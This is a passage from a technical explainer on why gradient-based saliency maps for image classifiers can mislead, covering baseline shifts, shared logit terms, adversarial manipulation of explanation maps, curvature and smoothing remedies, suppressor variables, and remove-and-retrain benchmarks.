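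For Integrated Gradients, the problem is how people set the baseline. In the table, the scores add up to 1 before the shift and 0 after it, and both totals are correct because the shifted model already outputs 1 at (0, 0). In the original units, that baseline is (−1, −3), so the two maps use different references for the input. Moving the baseline by the same shift always restores the original map, even for the checkerboard and the cat. Gradient times input has no baseline setting, so users have to check what zero represents. For example, if they subtract the average colour from their photographs, the average colour is the reference.

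Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data in a way that undoes the shift, but warn that this won't cover every transformation. Rescaling has the opposite effect to a shift. If an income feature switches from dollars to thousands of dollars and its weight grows a thousandfold, the plain gradient also grows a thousandfold, while gradient times input stays the same. A harmless change of units can therefore alter the result of either method. Integrated Gradients gives the same result under both shifts and rescaling, provided that the baseline is converted as well.

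The same paper adds that gradient maps can differ between networks with "identical predictions for every input". This is true if "predictions" means probabilities, but if it means logits, the claim is wrong for the plain gradient, because two functions that agree everywhere have the same derivative.

### A term that every logit shares

Suppose a classifier has two logits, *x*₁ and 0. The softmax gives the first class the probability $e^{x_1}/(e^{x_1}+1)$. Adding 10*x*₂ to both logits multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $e^{10x_2}$, which cancels. The probabilities stay the same for every input, but the gradient of the first logit changes from (1, 0) to (1, 10). In a map of this gradient's magnitude, *x*₂ now scores ten times as high as *x*₁, although *x*₂ has no effect on the classification.

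Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that any function of the input can replace 10*x*₂. A network's logit gradients can therefore show any pattern without its decisions changing. The problem also affects gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and other methods that explain a single logit.

The shared term disappears if one explains a difference of logits. In the example, subtracting the second gradient from the first gives (1, 10) − (0, 10) = (1, 0). The gradient of the log-probability of class *c* does this for all classes at once:

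$$\nabla\log p_c=\sum_j p_j\,(\nabla f_c-\nabla f_j),$$

where $f_j$ is the logit of class *j* and $p_j$ its probability. Likely rivals count most. If a network gives "cat" 60%, "lynx" 39% and everything else 1%, the map is almost entirely a contrast between cat and lynx. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) likewise finds that a backward pass from the softmax output gives a weighted contrast between classes, which a backward pass from a logit doesn't. It also notes that the original experiments on this method relied on the class probability to judge it, and that measure naturally favours a map derived from the probability.

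The gradient of a log-probability is tiny when the network is confident, because the weights of the other classes add up to only 0.001 at a probability of 99.9%. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random effects of training can then dominate the gradient. The gradient of a difference between two logits doesn't shrink in this way, but someone has to choose which other class to compare.

This is possible in principle, but ordinary training probably keeps the shared term small. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the log-probability of the correct class. Its derivatives with respect to the logits always sum to zero, so a training step never pushes all logits in the same direction through the final layer. Under plain gradient descent, the average of that layer's weights over all classes therefore stays at its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training includes weight decay. With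 1,000 classes and independent starting weights, that average starts at only about 3% of the size of a typical weight.

In such a network, the average logit is close to zero, so the gradient of the "cat" logit is roughly a contrast between "cat" and the average class. This makes it more meaningful than the counterexample suggests, though it can still highlight features that cats share with lynxes. Optimisers that rescale each weight's step separately, such as Adam, don't preserve this property exactly. One can check a given network by comparing the size of the average logit's gradient with that of a single logit's gradient.

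*DiffGradCAM* (2025) gives another reason not to rely on one logit. A small change to an image can raise another class's logit without changing the predicted label, and a map of only the predicted class's logit may miss the region that caused the increase. The paper proposes a version of Grad-CAM based on the full decision.

### Logits as a model of the data

If logit gradients can show any pattern, it is puzzling that they usually follow the object at all. Srinivas and Fleuret look for the answer in a second way to read a classifier. One can treat $e^{f_i(x)}$ as proportional to the probability of finding image *x* together with label *i*. Bayes' rule then gives back the softmax, and if all classes are equally common,

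$$\nabla f_i(x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid y=i).$$

On this reading, the map shows how to change the image to make it more typical of its class. A term shared by all logits affects how common an image is but not its class. In the example, raising *x*₂ by 0.1 makes an input $e^1\approx2.7$ times as common in both classes.

Any softmax classifier can be read this way, but cross-entropy doesn't train the network to match the real distribution of images. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that networks come close to matching it anyway, and that this gives the gradients their structure. To test this, they trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. One version used score matching, which adjusts the logit gradients to fit the data distribution. Another was trained to make that fit worse, and a third penalised large gradients. They then generated images by changing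 a random starting image step by step to raise a logit, and checked whether a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

The gradient maps looked clearest for score matching and the gradient penalty, and noisiest for anti-score-matching. This fits the hypothesis, but smaller gradients may be a simpler explanation for the clear maps under both methods. The score-matching objective itself penalises large gradients, and the gradient penalty alone produced more recognisable images than score matching did. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why the penalty works so well.

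They also replaced the lowest-scoring pixels with the image's average value and measured how much accuracy remained. Maps from the two networks with score matching or the gradient penalty were the best at identifying pixels unimportant to the ordinary network, ahead of that network's own gradient. A map computed from another network can't reveal anything peculiar to the network under study, so the result suggests that maps score well on this test by locating the object in general, much as they do in the occlusion tests on single-object photographs.

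Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret a classifier. If logit gradients are used anyway, they recommend computing them only on networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty. However, these penalties act directly on the logits, so they can change the shared term that cross-entropy does not constrain. The map may then look better because it describes typical images of the class, which Srinivas and Fleuret distinguish from explaining the decision. They also advise scoring pixel-removal tests by probability or accuracy instead of logits, which avoids this problem.

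Using log-probabilities solves the problem of the shared term but not the problem of small ripples. Adding 0.001 · sin(10,000*x*) to the loss changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10.

### Perturbations too small to see

Changing the image can have the same effect as adding a ripple to the function. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small classifier, labelled correctly. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a 0–255 scale, a change viewers can hardly see. When the changes were random, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients.

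That figure overstates the visible change. The top 1,000 pixels are about 2% of the image, so two unrelated maps would share only about 20 of them. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random changes barely affected the map's overall shape. The brightest speckles moved, but mostly within the same region.

Deliberate perturbations changed the maps much more. Ghorbani and colleagues searched for perturbations that moved the centre of the map as far as possible without changing the predicted label. In another test, they moved the bright region from a trailer truck to the cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

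Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and imposed a map of their choice. In one example, they gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, and in another they made the map spell out "this explanation was manipulated". They adjusted the image by gradient descent, penalising both the distance from the target map and any change in the network's output. They tested six methods on VGG-16, with 100 images for each. The label never changed, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001. Results were comparable on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121.

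The six methods included guided backpropagation and LRP with the z-plus rule. The maps from these two methods hardly depend on the class or the last layers, but they do depend on which early units are active, which a perturbation can change.

Sarpong and Commey generalize these findings, claiming that the change to the map "can be made arbitrarily large". This claim is too strong for a given ReLU network, because its gradient takes only a finite number of values. They also apply the claim to Grad-CAM, which neither of the two papers they cite tested.

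### Curvature

The function max(*x*₁, *x*₂) shows how a map can change completely while the output stays the same. The output is 1.001 at both (1.001, 1) and (1, 1.001), but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second, even though each pixel differs by only 0.001.

All inputs with the output 1.001 lie on an L-shaped line with its corner at (1.001, 1.001). The gradient is perpendicular to this line, so it turns 90 degrees at the corner. In a real network, the inputs that share an output form a high-dimensional surface, and the gradient is again perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore attribute the manipulation to the surface's curvature.

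Ghorbani and colleagues make a similar argument with the Hessian, the matrix *H* of second derivatives. A small perturbation δ changes the gradient by approximately *H*δ. They illustrate it with a single unit, *S* = *g*(*w* · *x*), and a perturbation that moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Each score then changes by the relative amount

$$\epsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_1\,\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)},$$

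where the norm adds up the absolute weights. For 150,528 equal weights with a Euclidean length of 1, this sum is 388, so tiny changes to many pixels add up.

The illustration shows why the number of pixels matters, but it can't explain the attacks. The relative change is the same for every pixel, so the whole map becomes brighter or darker without changing its pattern. Ghorbani and colleagues normalise their maps, which removes even that difference. For the pattern to change, the gradient has to combine parts with different weights, as it does for the maximum.

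Curvature may also help explain why Integrated Gradients was harder to manipulate. Changing the image moves the far end of the path by the full amount but barely moves the points near the baseline. Bhusal and colleagues derive a bound for a single smooth unit in which curvature therefore counts half as much for Integrated Gradients as for the plain gradient, relative to the distance from the baseline. But the bound for Integrated Gradients also has a term for the slope, so it isn't always smaller than the bound for the plain gradient.

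### Rounding off the kinks

Softplus, the rounded version of the ReLU, has the formula

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(t)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+e^{\beta t}).$$

A small β gives a gentle bend, and as β grows the bend sharpens until the function is almost exactly a ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on how much the normalised gradient can change between two nearby inputs with the same output. If the gradient stays above some minimum size between them, the change is at most β*C* times their distance along the surface of equal output, where *C* depends on the weights.

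One proposed remedy is to replace each ReLU with a softplus, with β around 1, when computing the map, and leave the classifier itself unchanged. For example, the maximum of *x*₁ and *x*₂ can be written as *x*₂ + max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), and its gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1) when *x*₂ overtakes *x*₁. With a softplus at β = 1, the gradient is (0.50025, 0.49975) when *x*₁ is larger by 0.001 and (0.49975, 0.50025) when *x*₂ is larger by 0.001, so each component changes by only 0.0005.

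On manipulated photographs, lowering β brought back the original map for all six methods. Attacks designed for the smoothed maps were possible but much less successful. SmoothGrad gave similar protection, but it needed 10 to 50 backward passes where softplus needed one.

For a single ReLU unit, SmoothGrad gives exactly the same slope as replacing the ReLU with softplus, if the noise follows a particular bell-shaped distribution close to a Gaussian. Dombrowski and colleagues stress that they prove this for one layer only, and the equality fails for two. The functions max(0, *x*) and max(0, max(0, *x*)) are identical, so SmoothGrad gives both a slope of 1/2 at zero. Softplus with β = 1 gives 1/2 for the first and 1/3 for the second. SmoothGrad smooths the function as a whole, but softplus smooths each unit separately, so the softplus map depends on how the network is written.

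Too much smoothing can also make the map uninformative. As β approaches zero in a network without max-pooling, the share of the signal that each unit passes back stops depending on the image. The map would then be the same for every photograph, and no attack could change it. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that gradient maps with small β came to resemble those of guided backpropagation and LRP, which is a reason to check whether the smoothed map still responds to the class.

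*Playing the network backward* describes the backward pass as a game in which a player at each ReLU either stops or continues. Replacing ReLU with softplus makes this choice random, with 1/β as the "temperature" that sets how random it is. This is a new way to interpret the remedy, but it doesn't determine which temperature to use.

### Training for steadier maps

The follow-up study *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) changes the network itself. It shows that the gradient changes by at most the largest size of the Hessian times the length of the path between the two images. The size of the Hessian depends on the weights and on the curvature of the activation function, which is at most β/4 for softplus. This suggests three remedies: weight decay, training with softplus, and a direct penalty on the Hessian.

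Computing the whole Hessian would take one backward pass per pixel, so its size was estimated from random directions. An experiment on CIFAR-10 combined all three remedies and measured the correlation between an image's maps before and after faint random noise was added to the image.

| Method | Ordinary network | With all three remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
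| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP, mainly the z-plus rule | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Moderate weight decay also made the network more accurate, while strong weight decay, a β below 5 or a heavy Hessian penalty made it less accurate. Mehrpanah and colleagues mention that smooth networks usually take longer to train than ReLU networks.

These correlations come from tests with random noise, so they don't show how well the networks resist a deliberate attack. A method with steadier maps also isn't necessarily more faithful. The z-plus rule's maps are steady partly because they lose the information from the later layers.

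Many current networks have no kinks because their activation functions are smooth. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that such functions are now the norm, and tests image transformers that use GELU and other models that use SiLU. At their sharpest points, GELU and SiLU bend as much as softplus functions with β of about 3.2 and 2, respectively. Smoothness alone doesn't make the maps stable, because a smooth function can still curve sharply.

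### Fragile networks and faulty maps

Ghorbani and colleagues answer an objection to their experiments. The gradient is supposed to measure sensitivity at one image, and it does so correctly both before and after the perturbation. If the two maps differ, the network is fragile and the method has worked correctly. In the example of the maximum, the output follows *x*₁ at the first point and *x*₂ at the second, so an unchanged map would give the wrong slope.

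This defends the plain gradient well as a derivative, but as with the zigzag, the slope can mislead about larger changes. Judging by the gradient at (1.001, 1), lowering *x*₁ by 0.1 should lower the output by 0.1. The output actually falls by 0.001, because *x*₂ then determines it. A doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy needs to know how the prediction changes when a whole region changes. For the truck, one could cover the cloud and see whether the "trailer truck" logit falls. If it doesn't, the manipulated map is correct about the slope but misleading about the cloud's contribution.

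The defence is weaker for guided backpropagation and the z-plus rule, whose maps aren't derivatives of the logit. A change in one of these maps may reflect different activations inside the network, but it doesn't show that the logit's slope has changed. The defence also doesn't apply to the constant shift, where the network responds to every change in the image exactly as before. Gradient times input changes only because zero now stands for a different pixel value. The shared term does change the logit's slope, and the gradient shows this correctly, but the logit is the wrong quantity for explaining the decision.

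A change in the map can also be accurate when the label stays the same, since a network can give two images the same label for different reasons. *eXIAA* (2025) attacks explanations by blending faint pieces of another image into the original while keeping the predicted probability nearly constant. If the network responds to those pieces, a map that highlights them is accurate, even though a viewer can't see them. A large change in the map therefore doesn't prove that the method failed. Testing that would require removing the added pieces one at a time and comparing the effect on the logit with the map's scores.

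### Recent attacks and guarantees

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends these attacks to models that process images and text together, such as CLIP. The attacker needs only partial knowledge of the model, and the paper reports that the perturbations work across architectures and explanation methods. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains that someone who controls the network can instead retrain it to produce misleading maps, without altering the image or changing the outputs on realistic data.

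Most defences reduce curvature, but users don't always need that. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) trains networks to have larger gaps between the scores of important and unimportant features. If two pixels score 5 and 1, the gap has to shrink by 4 before their ranking changes, whereas a change of 0.1 is enough if they score 1.1 and 1. Larger gaps therefore protect a list of the most important features, even if the scores vary.

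*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) offers a guarantee for each pixel. It treats the map as a segmentation, in which every pixel receives a label, and takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image. If one label wins clearly enough, no perturbation below a certain size can change the result. With two labels, noise of standard deviation σ and a winning share of at least *p*, the standard formula for that size is

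$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

For σ = 0.1, on pixel values from 0 to 1, and a share of 90%, *R* is about 0.13. This limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so if the perturbation is spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph, each value can change by less than a tenth of one brightness level. The perturbations of Ghorbani and colleagues, with up to 8 levels per value, can be about a hundred times as long. More noise gives a larger guarantee, but the vote then reflects how the network treats heavily distorted images. The guarantee covers only the stability of the labels, so a wrong label can be certified as easily as a right one.

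## A correct gradient on pixels that carry no evidence

The gradient of a linear model is the same list of weights for every input, so it has no noise, saturation or curvature. But it can still give a high score to a pixel that carries no evidence about the class. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain this problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, written for researchers who use classifiers to study brain activity.

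Their simplest example has two sensors:

$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d.$$

Here *s* is the signal of interest and *d* is an unrelated disturbance, such as a heartbeat that both sensors pick up. The earlier example of glare on an object pixel and a background pixel has the same form. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Because these weights have the same magnitude, both inputs look equally important, although *x*₂ contains only the disturbance. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

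The weight of *x*₂ depends on the disturbance, not on the signal. If the background pixel picked up the glare at half strength, the weights would have to be (1, −2) to cancel it. The background pixel would then have twice the weight of the object pixel but still contain no information about the object.

### Patterns from the covariance

To find where the signal appears, Haufe and colleagues turn the model around. They describe the inputs as a multiple of the output $\hat{s}=w\cdot x$ plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it, $x=a\hat{s}+\varepsilon$. Taking the covariance of both sides with the output removes the remainder and leaves

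$$a=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,\hat{s})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}=\frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The vector *a* is called the pattern. Each entry gives the average change in one input when the output rises by 1.

If the signal has a variance of 1 and the disturbance a variance of 4, then

$$\Sigma_x w=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

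The output has a variance of 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly locates the signal in *x*₁.

In a second example, two classes have the same average value of *x*₂ but different averages of *x*₁, and the noise in the two inputs is correlated. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), but its pattern is proportional to (1, 0). The means and covariances that Haufe and colleagues give imply that a classifier using *x*₁ alone would be wrong 6.9% of the time, and one using both inputs would be wrong 1.0% of the time.

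A pattern can also mark an input that the model ignores. Suppose a third pixel, *x*₃ = *s*, has a weight of zero. It has the same covariance with the output as *x*₁, so the pattern is (1, 0, 1), although changing *x*₃ never changes the output. Covariance also misses some nonlinear relations. If *s* is symmetric around zero, a pixel equal to *s*² depends entirely on the signal but has zero covariance with it.

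Brain researchers call this calculation the Haufe transformation. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses it to interpret models that predict behaviour from brain connections.

### Patterns for deep networks

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) extends patterns to deep networks. It distinguishes the function that extracts the signal, the signal itself, and the attribution, which is the signal's contribution to the output. With *s* = 1 and *d* = 2, the two-pixel input is (3, 2) and the output *y* is 1.

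| Quantity | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Function (plain gradient) | $w_i$ | (1, −1) |
| Signal | $a_i\,y$ | (1, 0) |
| Attribution | $w_i\,a_i\,y$ | (1, 0) |
| Gradient times input | $w_i\,x_i$ | (3, −2) |

The last result is the sum of the signal's contribution, (1, 0), and the disturbance's, (2, −2). The disturbance's two entries cancel when the map is summed but remain in the map itself, and Kindermans and colleagues attribute the noisy look of some LRP maps to this. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation return the weights (1, −1), because they differ from the plain gradient only at ReLUs and a linear model has none.

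In a deep network, Kindermans and colleagues estimate a pattern for each unit from training images. A unit followed by a ReLU only needs to cancel disturbances in inputs that activate it, so they estimate a separate pattern for those inputs:

$$a_+=\frac{\mathbb{E}_+[xy]-\mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{w\cdot\left(\mathbb{E}_+[xy]-\mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]\right)}.$$

Here *y* is the unit's value before the ReLU, and $\mathbb{E}_+$ is the average over inputs that activate the unit. PatternNet replaces each weight vector with the pattern $a_+$ in an otherwise ordinary backward pass, which gives a picture of the signal. PatternAttribution replaces it with the product of the weights and the pattern, which gives a map of contributions.

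To test the patterns, they subtracted the estimated signal from each unit's input and measured how well a linear model could still predict the unit's output from what remained. A good estimate should leave little to predict. In VGG-16, the weights did fairly well in the first layer, but in higher layers they were not much better than random directions. The estimated patterns did much better, and $a_+$ did best in the fully connected layers.

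This measure doesn't penalise an estimate that includes too much, because treating the whole input as signal leaves nothing from which to predict the output. A good score for single units also doesn't guarantee a good map. In a second test, Kindermans and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring patches of each photograph with their average colour. PatternAttribution lowered the predicted class's probability fastest, by a large margin, but a version with ordinary covariance patterns did worse than one based on the weights.

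The formula for $a_+$ also gives the wrong pattern when the disturbance doesn't average zero. Suppose *s* is 1 or −1 equally often and the glare averages 2. The unit is active when *s* = 1, and the average input is then (3, 2). Since $\mathbb{E}[y]=0$, the formula gives $a_+=(3,2)$ instead of (1, 0). The ordinary covariance pattern is still (1, 0). Kindermans and colleagues' claim that their estimator solves this linear example therefore holds only for a disturbance with a mean of zero. The error could matter in practice, because inputs to the deeper layers come from ReLUs and are never negative. Sixt and colleagues found that PatternAttribution also loses information from the later layers.

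### Which methods mark the suppressor

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, compared explanation methods on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and the disturbance in the upper left and upper right. A classifier could therefore use the upper right corner to cancel the disturbance in the upper left, even though the upper right contained no information about the class. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images each, added correlated noise and trained linear classifiers.

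Each map's score was the probability that a random pixel with signal ranks above a random pixel without it, where 0.5 is chance. With a strong signal, the covariance pattern, PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored close to 1. LRP and SHAP did moderately well, while LIME levelled off at around 0.6. Some methods, including LRP, assigned more importance to the upper right corner than to the lower left, which contained only signal.

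The benchmark favours patterns by design, because it counts a pixel as important if the signal appears there, which is what the covariance pattern estimates. PatternNet's maps for single images also closely matched its average map, even though they barely resembled the images. This match is unavoidable for a linear model, because its pattern is the same for every image.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores for the best classifier of two Gaussian features. If the noise in the features is correlated, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score, while the covariance pattern and PatternAttribution give it zero. The formula printed for Integrated Gradients squares the inputs, which is wrong for a linear model, but the correct score is still nonzero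 whenever the suppressor differs from its baseline value.

Wilming and colleagues credit this success to the methods' use of training data statistics. That can't be the whole reason, because a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features also uses such statistics but still gives the suppressor a nonzero score.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls methods that mark such variables "suppressor attributors". Research has also moved to nonlinear problems. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) hides tetrominoes, shapes made of four squares, in white noise, correlated noise or ImageNet photographs, so the correct location is always known. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) starts from the same two-variable example and looks for ways to reduce these false positives.

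### Explaining the function or the data

Calling a score for *x*₂ a false positive assumes that a map should show where the evidence is. Wilming and colleagues defend this assumption with a medical example. In it, a blood marker reveals a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women. A model that subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex diagnoses the disease more accurately, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes. A doctor who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

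The opposing view is that a faithful map should mark *x*₂ because the model uses it. In the second example of Haufe and colleagues, replacing *x*₂ with its average raises the error rate from 1.0% to 6.9%. An engineer needs to know about this dependence in case the second sensor fails or somebody tampers with it. The 2021 benchmark paper acknowledges that most saliency methods are meant to find features that influence the model's decision, and that both features are important in this sense.

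The two sides are answering different questions, and no method can answer the question about evidence from the network and the image alone. Take the function *x*₁ − *x*₂ and the input (3, 2) again, but let the data follow a different rule:

| Rule for the data | Signal and disturbance at (3, 2) | Output | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ = *s* + *d*, *x*₂ = *d* | *s* = 1, *d* = 2 | 1 | (1, 0) |
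| *x*₁ = *d*, *x*₂ = *d* − *s* | *s* = 1, *d* = 3 | 1 | (0, −1) |

The function, input and output are the same under both rules, but the evidence is in the first pixel under one and in the second pixel under the other. A method that uses only the network and the image must produce the same map for both, so it misplaces the evidence in at least one case. The plain gradient is (1, −1) in both cases, which correctly describes the function.

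Haufe and colleagues illustrate the difference with two users. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know which brain areas produce a signal. An engineer building a device for paralysed patients needs weights that extract the signal accurately, whichever inputs they fall on. PatternAttribution serves each user only partly, because it marks pixels that the model uses and that also carry the signal. In the three-pixel example it gives (1, 0, 0), so the engineer can't tell *x*₂, which the model needs, from *x*₃, which it ignores.

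### Removing pixels and retraining

The same distinction applies to pixel-removal tests. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced one called ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network on the altered images. A larger drop in the new network's accuracy indicates a better map.

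Retraining addresses a known weakness of occlusion tests, which is that altered images differ from those the original network was trained on. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of an already trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained on the altered images still reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from this mismatch with its training images rather than from lost information.

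The experiments covered 18 methods on three datasets, with five networks trained for each setting. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. Signed SmoothGrad did worse than a single map, while VarGrad and the version of SmoothGrad that averages squares did far better than random.

A fall in accuracy shows that the remaining pixels couldn't fully replace the information in the removed ones, but not that the original network used the removed pixels. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different network from the one that produced the map. In the three-pixel example, a map that correctly marks *x*₁ and *x*₂ would fail the test, because the new network could get the same signal from *x*₃ without losing accuracy. To detect such duplicates, Hooker and colleagues remove increasing shares of the pixels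 and look for a sudden drop in accuracy.

ROAR also doesn't settle the dispute over suppressors. In Haufe and colleagues' second example, it would rate *x*₂ as informative because a retrained classifier makes more errors without it, even though a network given only *x*₂ would perform at chance.

The layout of the removed pixels also affects the result. A new network can partly infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but when a whole patch is removed, the neighbours are missing as well. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that smoothing its own maps improved their ROAR results on CIFAR-10. A 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. The plain gradient's poor result may therefore be partly due to its speckled look.

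### Gradients that mark an uninformative block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, adapted ROAR to compare the highest-ranked pixels with the lowest-ranked. They trained one network on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, and another on images that kept only an equal number of pixels with the smallest gradients. Their score, DiffROAR, is the first network's accuracy minus the second's, and it averages zero for a random ranking.

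The gradients of a small fully connected network scored above zero on photographs of house numbers, but on Fashion-MNIST they were no better than random for most fractions of pixels kept. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever fewer than 40% of the pixels were kept, which means that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to a new network than those with the largest. Adversarially trained networks had consistently positive scores.

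Shah and colleagues conclude that ordinary gradients can suppress the informative features. This is a sound warning against using gradient size to find evidence, but a gradient can describe the network correctly and still get a negative score. In the second example of Haufe and colleagues, the best linear classifier has weights (1, 2). Keeping only *x*₂, the input with the larger gradient, gives an accuracy of 50%, compared with 93.1% for keeping only *x*₁. The classifier's exact gradient therefore scores −43 percentage points, the difference between the two accuracies.

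Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST to test gradients on images where the location of the evidence is known. Each image stacks two blocks in random order, one containing a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other a square with lines through it. Only the digit carries information about the class. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and setting the square's block to zero changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted both blocks.

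When the digit was always at the top, the gradients marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues use the term "feature leakage" for cases where the gradient for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images.

A classifier of ten-pixel images shows how this can happen. In each image, one of the first five pixels is 1 for one class or −1 for the other, and all the rest are zero. The sum *x*₁ + … + *x*₅ classifies every image correctly, and its gradient is 1 at all five positions, even though only one pixel is nonzero. The gradient is correct, since a small change to any of the five would change the output. Gradient times input marks only the right pixel here, because zero means that nothing is there. In BlockMNIST, it could still show the lines of the square, because those pixels are nonzero.

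Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer. Among the classifiers that separate the two classes by the largest possible margin, at least one has equally large gradients in every block where the signal can appear and zero gradients elsewhere. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds this classifier, but ordinary networks with 10,000 hidden units showed the same gradient pattern on the ten-pixel data.

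The gradients of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit in BlockMNIST and only the signal pixel in the ten-pixel data. There, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.35. Five such changes total 1.75, enough to reverse the sign of the simple sum. A network can resist this attack by ignoring any value between −0.35 and 0.35, which makes its gradient zero wherever the signal is absent.

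The gradient is exact for both kinds of network, but the networks compute different functions. An ordinary network can respond to a small change anywhere a digit might appear, whereas a robust one may respond only where it has detected a digit. A user can check whether an ordinary network relied on the contents of a marked block by blanking the block, as Shah and colleagues did, and seeing whether the prediction changes.
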